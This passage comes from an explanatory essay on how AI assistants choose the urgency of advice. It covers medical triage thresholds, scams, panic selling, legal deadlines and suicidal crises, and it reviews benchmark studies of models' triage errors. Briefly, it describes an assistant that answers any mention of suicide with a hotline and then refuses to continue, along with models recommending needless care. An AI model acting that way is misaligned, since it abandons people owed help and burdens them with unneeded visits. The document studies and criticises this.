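net benefit = (sick people sent / everyone) − (well people sent / everyone) × (C / L).

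When L is 50, fifty needless visits offset the benefit of catching one clot. Sending only those who answer yes catches nine clots per thousand users but causes 99 needless visits, which offset about two of those clots. The net benefit is about 0.007, equivalent to catching seven clots per thousand users with no needless visits. The net benefit is zero if nobody is sent and about −0.01 if everybody is.

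This gives the same ranking as average cost. Its advantage is that an evaluator can repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds and plot the results, a method called decision curve analysis. Readers can then find the threshold that fits their priorities and see which policy does best there. The next table makes a similar comparison for the train passenger, using average costs.

| Cost of a missed clot (L) | Action threshold | Send nobody | Send everybody | Send those who answer yes |
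|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 5.00 | 0.99 | 0.599 |

When L is 10, the question isn't worth asking, because even a yes raises the chance of a clot only to 8.3%. That is still below the threshold, so the assistant should suggest rest either way. When L is 500, the assistant should send everyone if it can't ask, but asking lets it spare most of them the trip.

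Asking and then following the answer is the best of these policies for any L between 11 and 891. Someone who puts L at 50 and someone who puts it at 500 would give opposite advice before hearing the answer, but the same advice afterward. So an assistant that asks good questions can work with a much rougher estimate of L. Asking also usually takes too little time to matter, though a user who faces fifteen questions may give up before the end.

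For advice with several levels, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, calculate net benefit at each boundary between levels, standardise it, and take a weighted average. Someone has to choose the weights, which reflect how much each boundary matters. When the team used this method to compare ways of judging dehydration in patients in Bangladesh, two newer models did better than the World Health Organization's rules.

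### Whose values set L

Doctors differ widely in how many needless referrals they would accept for each patient with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, put the question to 313 Dutch GPs. The most common answer was 10 to 25, which 26% chose, while 21% chose 5 to 10 and 19% chose 25 to 50. Three-quarters would accept no more than 50.

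These answers probably understate L, because they seem to average over all referrals, including the obvious ones, while the threshold depends on the least worrying patient the doctor would still refer. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* gives a better example of a borderline decision. One cut-off on a chest-pain checklist led to 29 additional referrals and 3 fewer missed cardiac events. That is about ten extra referrals for each additional case caught, which is worthwhile if L is 50 but doubtful if L is 10.

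Health systems sometimes set the threshold explicitly. Most British guidelines on suspected cancer do, according to *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025). In *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) used the records of 150,921 English adults to study thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3%. Under the formula above, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless investigation, and a 1% threshold implies that it is 99 times as bad.

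None of this shows what a particular user wants. The Dutch researchers didn't involve patients in their survey, though they concluded that science can't settle the acceptable ratio and that people outside medicine should help decide it. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient who has school-age children and badly wants to catch a cancer early with one who dislikes invasive procedures. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such preferences in the formula, so the threshold doubles for a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the usual weight.

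A sensible assistant would start from a published default and adjust it when the user gives a reason to. Yamin and colleagues similarly recommend asking about priorities or applying a clearly stated, safety-first default. Few users could choose a value for L, but many could say whether a trip would be worth making if it turned out to be unnecessary for nine out of ten people in their position.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that any model that makes a recommendation is already trading one kind of error against the other. Leaving L unstated therefore doesn't avoid the choice, but writing a number into the instructions may not be enough either. They told four open models that missing a future case of diabetes was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. Raising the stated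 weight of either error moved the answers in the right direction in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Those were older models that had to answer in one word without reasoning first. The more capable models that Yamin and colleagues tested generally followed such instructions much better.

### Crowded hospitals and unaffordable care

So far, C has included only the user's own costs, but a needless visit to a crowded emergency department also makes other patients wait. Suppose the extra waiting is as bad as two wasted afternoons, so C rises from 1 to 3. A visit that catches a clot delays other people too, so the net loss from missing one falls from 50 to 48. The threshold becomes 3/51, or about 6%. The flyer with a 1.7% chance of a clot should then stay at home unless the answer to a question raises the estimate.

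People have long disputed whether to count such costs. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) separates the analysis of what one patient should choose from cost-benefit analysis for a group, and a doctor treating a patient traditionally does the first. An assistant is in an unusual position because it advises one person at a time but applies the same policy to millions. If a million people in the train passenger's situation asked for advice, sending them all for care would cause 990,000 needless visits, while sending only those who answered yes would cause 99,000.

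The case against counting these costs is that users expect advice in their own interest. If an assistant played down a danger to keep a waiting room clear, they would have good reason to stop trusting it. Emergency departments also have triage nurses, who can put a stroke patient ahead of one with a sore calf. When two services would serve the user about equally well, it seems fair for the assistant to consider other patients, for instance by suggesting a same-day clinic, but it shouldn't understate the risk for their sake. Evaluators can score the two kinds of cost separately, as *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does with "harm" and "overburden".

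Users who can't afford care raise a more uncomfortable problem. If a visit would burden someone as much as losing ten afternoons, C is 10, the net loss from a missed clot falls to 41, and the threshold rises to almost 20%. The train passenger who answered yes, with an 8.3% chance of a clot, would fall below it. An assistant following this rule would send an insured user to the clinic but not an uninsured user with the same chance of a clot.

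The assistant should take the bill into account, because a user who can't pay may ignore the advice or go into debt to follow it. But poverty can raise L as well as C, since someone without savings or sick pay may suffer more from a long illness, and if both double, the threshold doesn't change. The assistant should describe the same risk to both users and then look for a cheaper way to act on it, such as a free nurse line or a low-cost clinic. If that brought C back down to 2, the threshold would be about 4%, and the passenger should go. The assistant also shouldn't infer from someone's spelling or postcode that they are poor and lower the urgency, since it can mention cheaper options to everyone.

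C can also be the larger cost. Selling a pension fund in haste during a crash, for example, can do more damage than waiting.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If L is large enough, the rule seems to justify urgent advice about almost anything. Suppose an ordinary headache has a one-in-a-million chance of being a bleed that is fatal unless treated in hospital. If a death is as bad as ten million wasted afternoons, the rule implies that everyone with a headache should go to the emergency department.

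The mistake is the figure of ten million. A person with forty years left to live has about 350,000 hours left. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of death gains them about 21 minutes of life on average, while the trip takes about four hours. Counting only time, the trip is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a death is above about one in 88,000. Most people value their lives at more than the hours in them, and their families would suffer too, so a threshold several times lower would be reasonable, but not one near zero. The trip also carries small risks of its own, such as a car crash or an unnecessary scan.

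Probabilities this small are also unreliable. An assistant has little basis for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk, although the case for acting on the first is ten times stronger. Taggart and colleagues criticise scoring systems that reward forecasters for warning of rare events at probabilities as low as 1%, because false alarms could erode public trust. An assistant that reacted to one-in-a-million risks would produce far more false alarms, since there are so many remote dangers.

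Still, an assistant shouldn't ignore every risk below some fixed probability, because some precautions take almost no effort. Telling a user with a headache to call an ambulance if the pain suddenly becomes the worst of their life takes one sentence, and hardly anyone will act on it needlessly. The harm may also extend beyond the user. If someone notices a faint smell of gas in a block of eighty flats, L includes what could happen to all the neighbours, while C is still only about a phone call and an engineer's visit.

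## Serious decisions in which haste does harm

High stakes are a reason to slow down in many serious decisions, though not with a possible blood clot, where waiting may do irreversible harm. Someone who has sent money, sold shares or signed a contract may never get back to where they were, while taking another day to think would have done little harm.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose someone finds a used van online for £6,000. It would be worth £7,000 to them, so a genuine sale would leave them £1,000 better off. The seller wants a bank transfer tonight because another buyer is interested. There is a 10% chance that the van doesn't exist, in which case the buyer loses the £6,000. On average, paying tonight gains the buyer

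0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £6,000 = £300.

An assistant that compared only paying with walking away would therefore recommend paying. But the buyer could also go and look at the van tomorrow. Suppose that a visit would always expose a fraud, and that a genuine van has a 20% chance of being gone by then. Waiting gains the buyer

0.9 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £720.

The extra £420 is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is the better policy unless a genuine van has more than a two-in-three chance of selling overnight. If the visit exposed only four frauds in five, waiting would still be worth £600.

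Most of that value comes from the payment being hard to reverse. Tricking someone into making a transfer is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims since October 2024. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), victims now get back 65% of the money they lose, though the figure ranges from 21% to 94% between payment firms. The table shows how refunds would change the van buyer's choice.

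| Share of a fraud loss refunded | Pay tonight | See the van first |
|---|---|---|
| None | £300 | £720 |
| 65% | £690 | £720 |
| 94% | £864 | £720 |

If a refund is nearly certain, the buyer does better by paying at once, although the bank then bears the loss. Waiting is also pointless if nothing the buyer could learn would change the decision. An assistant that recommends a delay should therefore be able to say what the user will learn by waiting. For example, advising the buyer to ask to see the van and its registration document is much better than telling them to sleep on it.

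### When a criminal sets the deadline

Fraudsters depend on haste. Researchers at the consumer group Which? identified their two main tactics as creating an overwhelming sense of urgency and coaching victims past their bank's warnings. Pressure is therefore itself evidence of fraud. Suppose that 80% of fraudulent van sellers would refuse to let the buyer visit before paying, but only 20% of genuine ones would. If this seller refuses, the chance of fraud rises from 10% to about 31%, and paying tonight would then lose the buyer about £1,150 on average.

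Warnings about fraud have a limited effect. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested eight versions of a simulated banking app on about 9,000 UK adults. Each participant handled three payment requests, one of them fraudulent, and earned money for identifying which were genuine. With ordinary warnings, 22% paid the fraudster. Extra messages about what they could lose and what other people do reduced that share by only about a fifth, and the effect had faded by the third request. The messages had no effect on a fake tax demand, perhaps because participants feared the tax office more than losing the money.

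Prominent buttons that let people cancel the payment, postpone it or call the bank worked much better. When the app combined them with warnings shown only on risky payments, the share of people who paid the fraudster fell to 4%. The share of legitimate payments that people completed also fell, from 57% to 50%. If blocking a legitimate payment is a hundredth as bad as letting a fraudulent one through, the buttons and warnings are worth using whenever the chance of fraud is above roughly 1 in 260. Rent paid to a familiar landlord is much safer than that, but a transfer to a stranger who is in a hurry probably isn't.

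The setting was artificial. Participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent, and a real scammer keeps talking. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which used the script of a scam call, a single warning made people only slightly more suspicious than no warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had 30 people, too few to rule out a useful effect.

Some governments have turned to compulsory delays. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a one-hour delay on most transfers above ₹10,000 to people and small firms, during which the payer could cancel. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. The paper acknowledges that users could exempt urgent payments, and that fraudsters might talk victims into doing so.

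It is hard to say how much such delays achieve. On 30 October 2024, British banks gained the power to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours (EMM Legal, *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*, 2024). Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023, but compulsory refunds also began in October 2024 and gave banks a strong reason to tighten all their controls.

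Evidence from the United States is a little more reliable because states changed their laws at different times. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) examines laws that let brokers and investment advisers hold suspicious payments from older clients and contact someone the client trusts. Reports of financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% in the second. These changes are small, but police also recorded fewer financial crimes against older people. Alabama's securities regulator told the researchers that nine in ten cases were handled by contacting the trusted person, and that holding the payment was a last resort.

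Delays also hurt some honest customers. *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a man whose bank stopped a payment for gold. He had fallen for a scam a week earlier, so the bank had reason to be suspicious, but it took days to explain what evidence it needed. Exchange rates moved during the four-day delay, and he paid an extra $5,000.

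An assistant can often warn a user earlier than a bank can, though it can't hold a payment. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) notes that some people are already committed to a purchase by the time they reach the payment screen. A user who asks whether a laptop is a bargain hasn't yet reached that point. If a user says that their bank's fraud team is on the phone and wants their savings moved to a safe account, the assistant should tell them bluntly to send nothing, hang up, and ring the bank on the number printed on their card. It should add that the caller may tell them to lie to the bank about what the payment is for.

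If the money has already gone, the user should instead call the bank immediately, because the bank has the best chance of stopping the funds in the first hour or so, before the criminals move them on.

### Selling in a falling market

Share prices also create pressure to act quickly, usually without a criminal involved. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (2021), Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues examined the accounts of 298,556 American households from 2003 to 2015. They defined a panic sale as a fall of at least 90% in a household's holdings of risky assets in a month, with at least half of the fall due to trades. About 0.1% of households panic-sold in a typical month, compared with 0.31% in October 2008.

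The researchers found that selling was sometimes the right decision. A typical household that sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further 17% loss. Selling after the market had bottomed out in early 2009 was very costly. When the data ended, 31% of all panic sellers had not returned to risky assets. Investors who rated their own knowledge as excellent were about twice as common among those who panicked in a crisis as among investors generally, so an assistant shouldn't be less cautious because a user sounds experienced.

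The stock market fall of April 2025 shows how quickly a sale can become expensive. S&P Global (2025) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 12.1% in four trading days after a tariff announcement, then gained about 11.8% by the end of the month. Someone who sold at the bottom and bought back at the end of April would have paid nearly 12% more for the same shares. S&P Global's analysts saw panic selling by small investors. But according to JPMorgan figures quoted in Axios' *Retail traders cash in on market rally* (2025), those investors put in $4.7 billion on 4 April, a day when the index fell by about 6%, so it isn't clear that small investors as a group panicked.

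The option-value argument is weaker here than for the van. An investor can buy shares back, though at a different price and perhaps after a tax bill, and one who waits is still exposed to further falls. The right choice depends mostly on when they will need the money. Someone with thirty years until retirement can usually take a week to think without much harm, but someone who needs the money for a house deposit in March may be right to sell some shares now, because they can't wait for a recovery.

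AI advice on money seems reasonably good in calm conditions but less good after a shock. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Taha Choukhmane and three co-authors collected prompts from 1,000 adults and simulated the lifetime effects of following replies from recent GPT and Gemini models. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models encouraged saving and diversified investment, but told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings. This advice was too urgent, since savings exist partly to give people time to adjust after a shock.

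Models that trade directly can be even hastier. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), researchers gave three models shares in a company and a single unsourced report that it was under investigation. Two sold in every case and the third, Luna, in 77%, nearly always selling the whole position. But when the researchers showed the models two famous hoaxes, a false news tweet and a false report about the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. The other two mostly sold. So a model can evidently wait for confirmation, but none of the three did so reliably.

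Many users acting in haste at once could make a crash worse. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI agents that managed many clients' savings and sold automatically when prices fell. Varying the agents' selling rules, spreading their trades over several days and adding a brake on mass selling cut the worst sell-offs by 63%, at no measurable cost to the clients. Using a wider range of AI providers made almost no difference. This was only a simulation, and it tested agents that trade rather than chatbots that advise, but it gives developers another reason not to have an assistant tell all its users to sell at the same time.

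The finance professor Pawan Jain recommends consulting a human adviser on choices that are hard to reverse, such as when to start claiming a state pension. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, he worries less about dramatic errors than about calm, confident answers that leave users feeling no need to call anyone. An assistant can avoid this by saying plainly that the decision is large and permanent and naming the facts it doesn't have, such as a spouse's age and health.

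### Court deadlines and contracts

People with legal problems face both real deadlines and invented ones. Someone sued in an American federal court generally has 21 days after receiving the papers to respond. If they don't, the court can rule against them without hearing their side. The deadline applies even if the claim is nonsense, so the assistant should establish the date before discussing the merits. It should also tell the user to contact a lawyer or legal aid office this week, since a lawyer needs time to prepare and can often get an extension if asked early.

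Suppose a 55-year-old American employee loses their job and the manager wants them to sign a severance agreement before they leave the building. The agreement would waive their right to sue for age discrimination. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider such a waiver, and 7 days to change their mind after signing. The lawsuit also had a 21-day period, but here it protects the employee from being rushed, so the assistant should advise them to take the document home.

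It helps to ask who set the deadline and what happens when it passes. A court's deadline has legal force, and the user can confirm it with the court, whereas a salesperson's deadline often passes without consequence. Regulators require cooling-off periods for some finance contracts. These periods let the user cancel after signing, but they set a real deadline for doing so.

Many legal choices have no deadline, and taking more time over them can improve the answer. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a financial planner who asked a chatbot how to structure her firm after her husband joined it. The chatbot confidently told her to become an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. After she supplied more facts, it recommended a different structure.

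### Suicidal crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide may urgently need contact with another person, but anything that delays an attempt protects life. Interviews with people who survived an attempt suggest that the most dangerous period is often short, sometimes minutes or hours, even when the underlying distress has lasted for years. These accounts rely on memory and can't include those who died. But most survivors do not later die by suicide, and suicide rates have fallen in several countries after a common method became harder to access. Both facts suggest that getting someone through a crisis often saves their life rather than just postponing their death.

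An assistant should therefore ask directly whether the person is thinking of ending their life and whether they are safe right now. Asking does not appear to plant the idea. If the danger is immediate, the assistant should urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, and to get someone they trust to stay with them. Whoever stays can also help move anything the person might use to harm themselves out of reach.

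Studies of crisis lines have generally found that callers become less distressed and less intent on suicide during the call. Few of these studies had a comparison group, because turning callers away would be unethical, and some callers would probably have felt better anyway. A phone number also helps only if the person uses it. An assistant could offer to help them work out what to say at the start of the call, or help them write a text to a friend.

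Escalating automatically can do harm too. If an assistant answers any mention of suicide with a crisis line number and then refuses to continue, a person who is telling someone for the first time may feel dismissed. In surveys and interviews, some people say they hide suicidal thoughts because they fear police involvement or forced admission to hospital. This evidence can't show how often escalation does harm, and it is no reason to avoid escalating when someone may be about to act. But a person who has had passing thoughts of death for months, with no plan or intent, usually needs a conversation and an appointment soon rather than an ambulance.

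The psychiatric triage test of 15 chatbots showed that assistants don't yet draw this distinction reliably, and other testers found that ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide alerts inconsistently. Whether or not the danger is immediate, the assistant should stay in the conversation, speak calmly, and keep offering a way to reach a person.

### Setting the pace

The assistant should set the pace for each step separately, however serious its answer sounds. Steps that protect the user or keep choices open, such as calling the bank or finding a lawyer, should come quickly. Steps that close off choices should wait as long as the user could still learn something that outweighs the harm of waiting. If waiting would also close off a choice, as it might with a blood clot, the assistant has to use the action threshold to compare the loss from acting with the loss from waiting.

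A single answer may need to urge quick action on some steps and delay on others. Suppose a tenant learns today of an eviction hearing next Thursday, and the landlord offers the tenant $2,000 to sign away the lease by tonight. Losing a home is serious either way, and the assistant should say so. It should tell the tenant to call a legal aid office today, to attend the hearing, and to sign nothing tonight.

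## How well current assistants choose the level

Several research teams have tested whether AI assistants recommend the right level of urgency. Nearly all of these tests are medical, probably because doctors can often agree on a correct level, which is much harder to establish for eviction notices or falling share prices. Companies replace their models every few months, so each result applies to the particular models tested.

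### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues started testing it two days after the launch for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5.

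The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history, and one that added findings such as blood test or examination results. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether something like poor insurance made it hard to get care. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels. Three doctors judged that half the vignettes had a single correct level. The table, which uses figures from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, shows how often ChatGPT Health chose that level.

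| Correct level | All versions | With test or examination findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could safely watch at home. It never sent a home-care case to the emergency department, and most of these errors were off by one level.

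ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 came from four vignettes: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Sixteen variations on one asthma attack are much less informative than sixteen different emergencies, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general. It missed none in a supplementary test with 128 prompts about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of 17%.

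The asthma answers are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of his inhaler had brought only partial relief. In one version, a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health correctly called this an early sign of poor breathing, but it treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and usually advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which was too long to wait.

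ChatGPT Health did better with a patient who had one swollen calf after long-haul travel, a case much like the earlier example of the sore calf. The doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24–48 hours. Twelve cases had this pair of acceptable answers, and ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice than either in only 2 of its 384 responses to them, so at least 30 of its 32 responses about the calf were acceptable. When both answers were acceptable, it recommended the later visit 72.7% of the time.

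An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The objection was reasonable, because the study's prompt required the assistant to use only the information in the message, pick one letter from A to D, and choose even if it would normally ask a question.

### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they used six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran one standard variant of each of the 60 vignettes, first with the original prompt and then in three other formats. For two of these formats, a language model rewrote the cases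 in a patient's voice, and a doctor checked that the facts and the apparent urgency had not changed. The next table gives the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | 21% | 50% |

Every one of the misses behind the 50% was advice to get care the same day, so the figure is weaker support for the original result than it appears. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". The two language models that graded the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached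 to it, so they generally put this advice in the 24–48 hour category. When the models being tested had to answer the same message by picking a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time.

Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, using its own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 25 and 0, while both Claude models got every answer right in both formats. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every free-text result, and an under-triage rate from a single format could be far too high or far too low.

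Some of the original criticism still holds after the replication. The six models did badly on the asthma attack without test results in every format. They chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text answers when the prompt was in the patient's voice. Doctors may disagree about whether this is a mistake. The three who set the original answer key relied on published asthma guidelines, while the doctor who audited a sample of the new answers thought same-day care was appropriate. The practical difference also depends on the time of day, because "today" more or less means the emergency department at nine in the evening but could mean waiting another eight hours at nine in the morning.

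The replication also does not show that ChatGPT Health itself handles emergencies reliably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it missed only one emergency in four on the standard variants, but those variants overstate its performance. On the asthma case without test results, it recommended the emergency department in just one of 16 variants, which happened to be the standard one.

### A preference for the middle

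ChatGPT Health was most accurate on the two middle levels. Random errors would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a middle level can be missed in two directions and the highest or lowest level in only one. Older models were also most accurate in the middle. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed tests of models up to GPT-4. On average, these models recognised 94% of cases that needed an ordinary appointment, but only 67% of emergencies and 11% of cases suitable for self-care.

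"See a doctor soon" is rarely more than one level of urgency off, which makes it tempting advice, but a one-level error does far more harm in an emergency than it does for a sore throat.

The over-triage figure also needs some care because it comes from only four cases. The doctors thought that a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding could monitor it at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended a higher level in 31 of 32 responses. Those 31 responses account for more than a third of its over-triage of home-care cases. Many people would want a doctor to look at rectal bleeding, so advice to book a routine visit would hardly be alarmist.

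Missing test results explain much of the rest. When given a negative strep test result, ChatGPT Health told the patient with a sore throat to stay at home every time. Without the result, it recommended a visit in 13 of 16 responses, often because it couldn't rule out strep. The researchers kept the same correct answer for both versions. People at home seldom have a strep test result, so the version with only symptoms is closer to ordinary use, but advising a visit is also easiest to defend in that version.

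### Failing to ask

Neither study allowed for a clarifying question, which is often a good first reply to a vague message. *CARE-Bench*, published in August 2026, presents each case in stages, as a patient might disclose it over several messages. After each stage the model writes a reply, and GPT-5.5 classifies it as one of four actions: asking for more information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending a non-urgent visit, or recommending urgent care. The main test gave 269 of these stages to 11 models, both without instructions and with a short request to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

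Asking a question was the right step in 74 of the rounds, but the models did so only 19% of the time without instructions and 33.5% of the time with them. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit before they had enough information to choose a level. At the last stage, when they had all the patient's information, the instructed models chose the right action 74% of the time, compared with 58% across all stages. Some of that improvement arises because the last stage has fewer cases that call for a question, and the models did worst on those cases. But the result still suggests that the models were worse at timing their advice than at medical judgement.

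The free-text answers in the replication were somewhat better in this respect. About 37% asked the patient a question, and 60% made the advice conditional on a fact the model lacked, such as a glucose reading. If the user can check the fact, a condition serves much the same purpose as a question and saves a message. A condition is less useful when the user can't tell whether it applies.

Asking also helps only if the model uses the answer well, and a model could ask an excellent question but still keep its first impression. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models a growing transcript of a nurse-patient conversation and had them predict the urgency level at five points. The models picked out relevant facts from the later exchanges, but as the conversation went on, they assigned less probability to the correct level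 and their predictions clustered in the middle of the scale.

### Two models with opposite faults

The *CARE-Bench* error rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro with the short instruction show why a single accuracy score isn't enough to determine which model gives better advice.

| Error | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recommend professional care when the user needed it | 5.5% | 63.7% |
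| Recommended professional care needlessly or too early | 56.9% | 14.6% |
| Did not recommend urgent care when the user needed it | 9.8% | 37.3% |
| Recommended urgent care needlessly or too early | 16.5% | 6.0% |

The user needed professional care in 146 of the 269 rounds. Compared with GPT-5.5, Gemini Pro recommended care needlessly about 52 fewer times but missed the need for it about 85 more times. On this mix of cases, Gemini Pro's results would be better only for someone who thought a needless visit was worse than a missed case.

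Which model is better depends on how many of its users need care and how bad a missed case would be. If only one user in ten needed care, GPT-5.5's caution would do more good than harm only if a missed case were more than about 6.5 times as bad as a needless visit. The same comparison sets the action threshold. Most people would accept that ratio for a possible clot, but perhaps not for a mild rash, so a hospital and a pharmacy might need different models for their websites.

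The exact rates are less certain than the contrast because the test capped replies at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which may have cut 9% of them short. A wordy model that put its recommendation last would have lost marks when its reply was cut off.

### Conflicting signals in one answer

It is sometimes hard to tell which level an answer recommends. In the dizziness example from *CARE-Bench* mentioned earlier, ChatGPT-5.5's reply of 20 May 2026 first told the user to sit or lie down, sip water and perhaps eat something. It then said to call 911 or get to emergency care if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of more than a dozen other signs. It went on to list common causes, from a skipped meal to anxiety, and ended with several questions.

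The condition for calling 911 is especially confusing. Someone who types "I feel dizzy" may have only just become dizzy, so a user who takes the condition literally might well call. Another might see low blood sugar in the list of causes and stop there. *CARE-Bench* counts asking a question, with brief safety precautions, as the right next step.

Warnings about danger signs belong in such a reply, since the user may never answer the questions, but the number of signs and their placement are a problem. The assistant would be clearer if it told the user to sit down and then asked about a few signs, such as weakness on one side, slurred speech or chest pain. It would tell the user to call an ambulance at once if any is present, and otherwise to describe how the dizziness started. It could leave common causes for the next message.

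In a Japanese study, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) found a starker conflict between the recommended step and its deadline. Harada had gpt-4o-mini fill in separate fields for the main action, when to take it, and what to do if things got worse. In urgent cases, the main action was not urgent enough in 99.7 to 100% of outputs, depending on the settings. For a sudden severe headache, swollen lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop, the model usually chose self-care as the main action, even though it often called for immediate action in the timing field.

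Harada's audit probably overstates the danger from an ordinary assistant. Its prompts told the model to behave like a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so the model may have been imitating a worried, untrained person. The model, gpt-4o-mini, is also a small one from 2024. The audit is most useful as a warning to evaluators, because anyone who checked only for urgent language would have passed many of these answers.

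### Tone and other people's opinions

The urgency of an assistant's advice should depend on the facts of the case, but the user's writing style can also affect it. Gourabathina and colleagues compared five models with ten doctors on whether patients should manage at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual doctors did (90.5%). When the researchers rewrote the messages in more emotional or colloquial language, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

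Changing the tone of a message can change its meaning, and a doctor might reasonably worry more about a patient who sounds frightened. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after a rewrite, including rewrites that altered or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the doctors' accuracy barely changed. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the rewrites often made this worse. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well be more consistent.

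Other people's remarks also affected ChatGPT Health's advice. In borderline cases, the share of responses with a changed urgency level rose from 3% to 13% when the prompt included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Nearly all the changed answers were still within the range the doctors accepted. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of the patient's race or sex, but had too few under-triaged cases to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

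### Suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios in which the user described suicidal thoughts, with and without medical findings. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, a man had thought about a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when he added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether he needs a crisis line.

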